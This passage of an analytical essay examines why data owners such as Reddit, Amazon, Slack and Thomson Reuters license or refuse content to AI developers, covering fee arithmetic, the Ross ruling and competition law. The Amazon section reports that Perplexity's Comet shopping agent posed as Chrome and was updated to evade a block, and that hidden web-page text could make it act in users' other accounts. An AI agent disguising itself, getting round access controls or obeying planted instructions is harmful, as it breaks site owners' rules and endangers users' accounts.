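Nobody outside Google knows how many sites have opted out. Researchers can count refusals of Google-Extended because robots.txt files are public, but the new setting is in each site owner's private account. The publishers who have spoken about it were mostly waiting. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported a call in July for publishers to use the setting. But in November Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" because publishers didn't know how many visits the AI features sent.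 The Economist's team hadn't tested the setting either. The timing was also bad, because few review sites want to experiment with their Google visibility in the week of Black Friday, the busiest shopping week of the year.

In early December, Google extended click figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode to publishers worldwide, ahead of the British deadline, according to Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026). In the UK, Google also adds a tag to the web address when someone clicks through from an AI answer. Southern (2026), in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, warns that the tag stays in the address if the reader shares the link, so a site owner who counts only tags will overestimate the clicks from Google's AI.

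Owners can see from the new figures how many visits they would lose by opting out. They still need an experiment, such as the split-folder test suggested earlier for OpenAI's search crawler, to find out how many they would regain.

Opting out should work best for pages that other sites can't replace. Far fewer outlets carry a particular piece of commentary than a particular news fact, so a newspaper could exclude its columns and exclusive investigations but leave its routine news in. Folder-level control already allows this where a site keeps those pages in separate folders, and page-level control will make it easier.

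### Whether a free choice leads to a price

The CMA expects its rules to strengthen publishers' bargaining position in content deals with Google. Their position can improve even if opting out brings back no readers, because an owner may accept a small temporary loss to get a fee.

Suppose a newspaper's visits from Google are worth $8 million a year, and its articles add $2 million a year to what Google could earn from AI answers using other sources. Google would pay at most $2 million a year for the articles. When the newspaper could withhold them only by leaving Search and losing the $8 million, Google could ignore the threat. If opting out now costs the newspaper only $100,000 a year in lost links, it can afford to hold out for a fee. A price can therefore form only if publishers can refuse AI use without leaving Search, but that price still depends on how much their content adds to Google's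 earnings.

Google can also influence the decision by giving publishers more to lose if they refuse its AI. It has made links in its AI answers more prominent and added carousels of timely articles. It also lets users choose publishers they want to see more often in search results, a feature whose use has grown sevenfold this year. David Buttle, who founded the publishers' coalition SPUR, told Digiday that Google wants to send publishers just enough visits that they stay in voluntarily without being paid. If he is right, publishers will get visits in return for their content, but Google can reduce those visits later.

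Tobitt reported that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out of AI indexing, which suggests Google also values a commitment to stay. A publisher considering such a deal should count the loss of that option against it, particularly while nobody knows what opting out is worth.

Singh and Scott Morton would go further than the present setting and require Google to ask permission first. Sites whose owners did nothing would then be excluded, as they are under Cloudflare's default block, and Google would immediately lose most of the sites it can now use in place of those that refuse. It would have to offer owners something to get them back, although it might need only a few good sites on each subject.

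They also discuss limited collective bargaining and having a court or regulator set the rate, because ending the tie would still leave thousands of publishers facing one dominant buyer. The CMA has left room for such measures by saying it will keep its rules under review and, if necessary, bring forward work on ensuring "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.

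## Owners whose own product competes with the AI product

Most publishers lose readers to AI answers but don't sell an AI product themselves. Thomson Reuters, Amazon, Salesforce and Reddit all sell a service that does much the same job as the AI products whose developers want their data. Such owners have more to lose by supplying a developer, and sometimes no fee can cover the loss.

Suppose a legal database costs a law firm $10,000 a year. A start-up wants to put its contents into an AI research tool that will sell for $3,000. Let s be the share of the tool's customers who would otherwise have subscribed to the database. For each customer the tool wins, the owner loses $10,000 × s on average, and the start-up can't pay more than the $3,000 it collects. A licence can benefit both sides only if:

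10,000 × s < 3,000

So s has to be below 30%. If the tool sells mostly to small firms that couldn't afford the database, s might be 10%, and any fee between $1,000 and $3,000 per customer would work. If it sells to the database's existing subscribers, s is close to 100% and the owner should refuse every offer. The start-up's other costs would narrow the range.

This suggests a way to tell whether an owner is refusing because the AI developer competes with it. Such an owner keeps refusing as the offer rises but sells the same material to buyers who don't compete with it, whereas an owner that only wants more money signs once the offer is high enough.

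### Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence

Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026) traces the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence to 2014, when a group of students started what became Ross. Ross built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It asked to license Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial judge's 2025 opinion.

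Court opinions are public, so Ross could get them elsewhere, but it lacked a large set of legal questions matched with good and bad answers. It bought about 25,000 memos containing such questions and answers from a contractor, whose lawyers had drawn on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write of the points of law in each opinion. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021.

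In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. He found that Ross used them "to create a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the case as the first appeal over AI training and fair use. The judgment was partial, so the trial court still has to decide the remaining issues.

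Competing with Westlaw hurt Ross's fair use defense. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler (2026), Ross conceded at the June argument that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user. But competing with an owner doesn't automatically defeat fair use. In April the same court had held that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably entitled to republish copyrighted standards that the codes incorporate, partly because the standards body hadn't proved that UpCodes took its customers.

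The ruling probably helps database owners more than newspapers. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect a quick test of how far the reasoning extends. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) says that Ross competed more directly with Thomson Reuters than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with the copyright owners in their cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection matters for headnotes, which often restate what a judge has already written.

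Thomson Reuters reports income from licensing content from its news agency, Reuters, to AI developers, but it refused to license its legal database, Westlaw, to Ross. We would expect this if the company weighs licensing income against lost customers. A general chatbot doesn't take Reuters' main customers, who are other media companies, while Ross wanted Westlaw's customers.

Owners don't always refuse to supply a competitor. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, has its own AI assistant, yet in June 2025 it agreed to supply Harvey, a legal AI start-up. Lawyers using Harvey can get answers drawn from LexisNexis's collection, with citations. LexisNexis can end that service when the contract ends, whereas a developer that has trained a model on a database keeps the benefit. LexisNexis's parent company had also invested in Harvey, so it shares in Harvey's gains.

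### Amazon and shopping agents

During 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file to disallow more AI crawlers and agents, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. In November it sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to Amazon's complaint, Comet identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and within a day of a technical block Perplexity released an update to get around it.

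Amazon gave security and the quality of the shopping experience as its reasons. Perplexity replied that an agent acts with its user's permission and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, reasoning that a customer's permission wasn't the same as Amazon's. The appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

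The security concern is real. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text on a web page could make Comet act in a user's other accounts. But Amazon also has advertising revenue and sales to protect. It took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results, and an agent that picks a dehumidifier by price and noise level ignores that placement. The agent might also find the machine cheaper at another shop. Amazon does not seem to object to agents in principle, because it has its own assistant, Rufus, and since April 2025 has tested an agent called Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

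Other retailers have made different choices. Etsy and merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops, were the first partners when OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025. Walmart joined in October, even though it has its own assistant, Sparky, and a growing advertising business. A likely explanation is that Walmart has a lower s in the earlier arithmetic, since it has fewer online shoppers to lose and ChatGPT might bring it people who would otherwise have gone to Amazon.

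Walmart's experience also shows that companies can reconsider cooperation. In March 2026 it said that people who could buy inside ChatGPT completed purchases a third as often as those who clicked through to its site. It then planned to put Sparky inside ChatGPT, which would give it more control over the sale. eBay took a position between Walmart's and Amazon's. Since February 2026 its user agreement has banned agents from buying without its permission, but it can approve some.

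### Salesforce and Slack

Salesforce owns Slack, a messaging service that companies use for much of their internal discussion. Glean and similar firms sell AI search tools that answer employees' questions from all of a company's systems. These tools work best when they can copy Slack messages into their own index in advance, as a search engine does with web pages.

Slack changed its terms on 29 May 2025 to forbid outside developers from exporting messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies, or using the data to train language models. It also limited new commercial apps that it hasn't approved for its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At 21,600 messages a day, copying five million messages would take almost eight months. The limit doesn't apply to tools that a company builds for its own use.

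Slack said it wanted to protect customers' data as AI changes how companies use that data. It offers developers a live search service instead, which returns relevant messages when an employee asks a question and leaves developers nothing to store. Glean told its customers that the change would make it harder to use their own data with the AI product of their choice.

Security is a good argument for live search, because an outside copy may not reflect the change when an employee deletes a message or leaves a private channel. Server load is a much weaker explanation for the ban on copies, since copying a message once takes fewer requests than searching Slack for every question. Rivalry could also explain the ban. Salesforce sells AI search and agents that work on the same messages, and live search makes an outside tool depend on Slack for every answer.

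OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete with Salesforce for business customers, but their products can still search Slack through approved connections. Slack's restriction therefore limits how the data is used rather than banning particular rivals, so it looks more like LexisNexis's arrangement with Harvey than Thomson Reuters' refusal of Ross.

### Reddit as seller, rival and plaintiff

Reddit signed licences with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and Google's is reportedly worth $60 million a year. The contracts let both companies train models on Reddit's posts and display the posts in their AI products, according to The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google*. When Reddit listed its shares that year, it put the total value of its data contracts at $203 million.

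Reddit then disallowed all crawlers in its robots.txt from about 25 June 2024, though Google could still search the site (Willison, 2024). Willison thought the licence was the likely cause but noted that nobody had confirmed this. Reddit denied the link and blamed search engines that wouldn't make enforceable promises about using its posts for AI.

In December 2024 Reddit introduced Reddit Answers, an AI service that answers questions using Reddit's own discussions. MarketBeat (2026) puts its use at about 15 million queries, on a platform where about 80 million people search each week. Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI also gave it access to their models, which helped it build AI features like this. Reddit now competes to answer people's questions with the companies that pay to use its posts.

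| AI developer | Competing product | Pays Reddit | What Reddit has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI Overviews, AI Mode, Gemini | Yes | Licensed in 2024, renewal in doubt in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Yes | Licensed in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude | No | Sued in June 2025 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity's search service | No | Sued in October 2025 |

Payment can explain why Reddit treats the four developers differently, but rivalry can't, because all four offer AI answers. In its suit against Anthropic, Reddit accuses the company of taking posts without a licence and of accessing Reddit more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputes this. The Perplexity suit also names three firms that Reddit accuses of scraping its posts from Google's results pages. To gather evidence, Reddit published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and says the post's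 contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

Reddit's licence renewal with Google is harder to interpret. On 22 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access to its content for AI. The licence was nearing its end, and executives wanted a price based on use instead of the flat fee, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* (2026). Jaźwińska, a researcher at the Tow Center, had already described a proposal under which Reddit's fee would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. Quartz (2026) reported that other owners, including People Inc. and The Economist, were also reconsidering how to work with Google.

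Refusing the licence would pay Reddit only if granting it reduced revenue by more than the $60 million fee, which is 2% of the roughly $2.92 billion Reddit earned from advertising over the four quarters to September 2026. People who log in or use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). That leaves at most $585 million a year from logged-out visitors on the web, the group most exposed to Google. If the licence harmed only that income, the loss would have to be more than a tenth of it to exceed the fee. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because some people who arrive from Google later become regular users.

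Ending the licence might not win back those visitors, because Google could still use Reddit's pages in AI Overviews unless Reddit also used Google's new opt-out setting. The reported possibility of a refusal therefore looks mostly like bargaining over the price. A Reddit spokesperson said the company was negotiating as any business should and that its goals hadn't changed.

Agarwal and Sen suggest that licensing could also leave owners financially dependent on Google, and that this might explain Reddit's hesitation. But the fee is 2% of revenue, so it can't create much dependence. Reddit depends on Google far more for visits, which are falling whether or not it renews the license.

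Investors seem to want the licences. Reddit's shares fell about 9% after the Journal's report. They fell a record 21% after the company announced no new data licences with its second-quarter results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Investors were also worried about weaker traffic from search, so the missing licences may explain only part of the second fall. On that quarter's earnings call, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, contrasted its product with AI answers, saying "People don't want a summary of Reddit. They want Reddit" (Reddit, 2026).

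In October, losing visits became the larger problem for Reddit. Search referrals fell by more than a million a week on average, and the company warned that its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that Huffman's leading hypothesis for the cause was AI Overviews and AI Mode, though he also mentioned lower rankings for machine-translated pages. Schwartz's *Reddit Continues To Decline* (2026) reported on 30 November that the losses had continued.

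In October, Reddit announced a login requirement, so far only as a test planned for one or more markets outside the United States. The requirement could put most posts out of reach of every crawler, licensed or not, and Reddit would lose many of its remaining visits from search. Reddit's stated reasons include better recommendations, better targeted advertising and more control over access to its data. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) also lists keeping AI from scraping its content. Starting abroad limits the risk, since international users bring in only a fifth of revenue. Unlike the lawsuits, this step would lose Reddit visitors even if every AI developer paid, so rivalry explains it better than it explains anything else Reddit has done. But better advertising to logged-in users could be reason enough without any rivalry.

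### Owners that license widely

If competition leads owners to refuse to sell content to AI developers, owners that an AI product barely threatens should sell readily. Academic publishers seem to fit this pattern. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced in May 2024 that it would give Microsoft access to academic content for an initial $10 million, and its AI income that year passed $75 million. Wiley reported $40 million from AI licensing in the year to April 2025. University libraries buy most of these publishers' journals, and a researcher who has to check and cite an article still needs the article itself.

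The publishers don't describe chatbots as weak rivals, and the terms of their deals suggest that they considered substitution and sold the material, or the kind of use, that would harm them least. Informa stressed the income and the protections in its contract, including limits on verbatim extracts and attention to detailed citations. Those limits would be unnecessary if a chatbot could never replace the text. Wiley first sold older books, which put its current journals at less risk.

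Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, has sold its own AI research assistant since 2024 and announced no comparable sale of content to a chatbot developer in 2024 or 2025. This difference is what we would expect if publishers withheld content from competitors. But the comparison covers only three publishers, and Elsevier could have signed contracts without announcing them.

Authors' interests may differ from their publisher's. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that 17 of 24 major data deals, including Wiley's, paid only the intermediary, not the people who created the data. A publisher that keeps the whole fee has more reason to sell than one that must share it. Cambridge University Press, by contrast, asked its authors to opt in first.

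Competition has not stopped image libraries from licensing content to AI developers. An image generator trained on stock photographs makes pictures that customers can use instead, so it competes more directly with the library than a chatbot does with a journal. Shutterstock nevertheless licensed content to OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon, and earned $104 million from such licences in 2023. It also sells its own AI image generator.

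Shutterstock probably couldn't have stopped image generators by refusing to license its images. Stability AI trained its generator, Stable Diffusion, on a public collection of links to billions of images scraped from the web. Competition gives an owner a reason to withhold content only if the rival can't easily replace it, as with the messages in a company's Slack account.

Getty Images, another large library, sued Stability AI in 2023 and launched its own image generator later that year. Rivalry may not explain the lawsuit, because Getty said when it sued that it had licensed other developers for AI training and that Stability had never asked for a licence. In November 2025 the English High Court rejected most of Getty's case, and Getty is also suing in California. In October 2025 Getty licensed Perplexity to display its pictures with credits and links. Getty earns money from that use, whereas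 generated pictures may replace its sales.

### Telling rivalry from simpler reasons

The cases differ in how much of the refusal rivalry explains.

| Refusal | Evidence of rivalry | Simpler reason | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters to Ross | A judge found that it refused because Ross competed | None apparent | The court record largely settles it |
| Amazon to Comet | Amazon has its own assistant and buying agent, and depends on advertising | Security | Whether it admits agents that identify themselves and pass a security test |
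| Salesforce to firms copying Slack messages | It sells AI search of the same messages | Security of outside copies | Whether it lets its partners or its own products keep copies that it denies to others |
| Reddit to Anthropic and Perplexity | Reddit Answers | They hadn't paid | Whether it would license either at the price that OpenAI pays |
| Getty to Stability AI | Its own image generator | Stability hadn't paid | Whether it would license a general image generator at any price |

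Price is the easiest explanation to test, because a later contract would reveal it. If Reddit renews with Google on a usage-based fee, its threat to refuse was bargaining. If the reason is server load, the owner should limit every bot equally. If the reason is security, the owner should set a standard that a rival can meet. A refusal is also more suspicious if it follows the launch of the owner's own product than if it came years before.

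These cases can't show how often rivalry causes a refusal. Journalists and courts are more likely to notice a refusal when the two companies compete, so a list of well-known disputes will contain too many rivals. If 30 of 100 owners with a competing AI product refused developers, and 270 of 900 other owners also refused, the rate would be 30% in both groups and rivalry would make no difference. A reporter could still write 30 stories about owners shutting out rivals. A proper test would start with a list of owners chosen without regard to disputes, record which of them sell a competing product, and compare refusals at similar prices and levels of risk. Counts of robots.txt files don't record which owners have competing products, but they show that few shops refuse AI crawlers, so Amazon is not a typical retailer.

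### When refusing a rival is unlawful

Competition law generally lets a company refuse to deal with another company, even because the two compete. In the United States, an owner would have a duty to deal with a rival only if it had monopoly power, which most content owners don't have, and even then only in narrow circumstances. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket that it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, but said in 2004 that the case was at or near the outer limit of liability. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook could have a general policy of denying rival apps access to its platform.

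European law goes further against a dominant company, particularly if it holds something that a rival can't do without. In the 1995 *Magill* case, Irish and British broadcasters had refused to license their programme listings to a publisher that wanted to print one weekly guide for all channels. The EU's highest court ruled against them because the listings were indispensable, the refusal blocked a new product that people wanted, and the broadcasters had no good justification. In February 2025 the same court made it easier to challenge a refusal by a dominant company that has already opened its platform to outside developers. Google had kept an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, its system for car screens, and the court held that the app's maker didn't have to show that access was indispensable.

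Few of the refusals described here would be easy to challenge on this basis. An AI developer could argue that Slack is open to outside developers and that nobody else holds a customer's Slack messages, but it would also have to prove that Salesforce is dominant, which would be hard because Microsoft Teams has far more users than Slack. Reddit's discussions are hard to replace, but ChatGPT and Claude answer most questions from other sources. Ross counterclaimed that Thomson Reuters had broken antitrust law by tying its search tool to its database of court decisions, but the September 2026 ruling dealt only with copyright.

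An owner takes more legal risk by withdrawing access than by never granting it. The Aspen company had sold the joint ticket for years before ending it, and Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps. A dominant owner that gave AI developers access and later cut off only those that had become rivals would find its conduct harder to justify than one that had refused them from the start.
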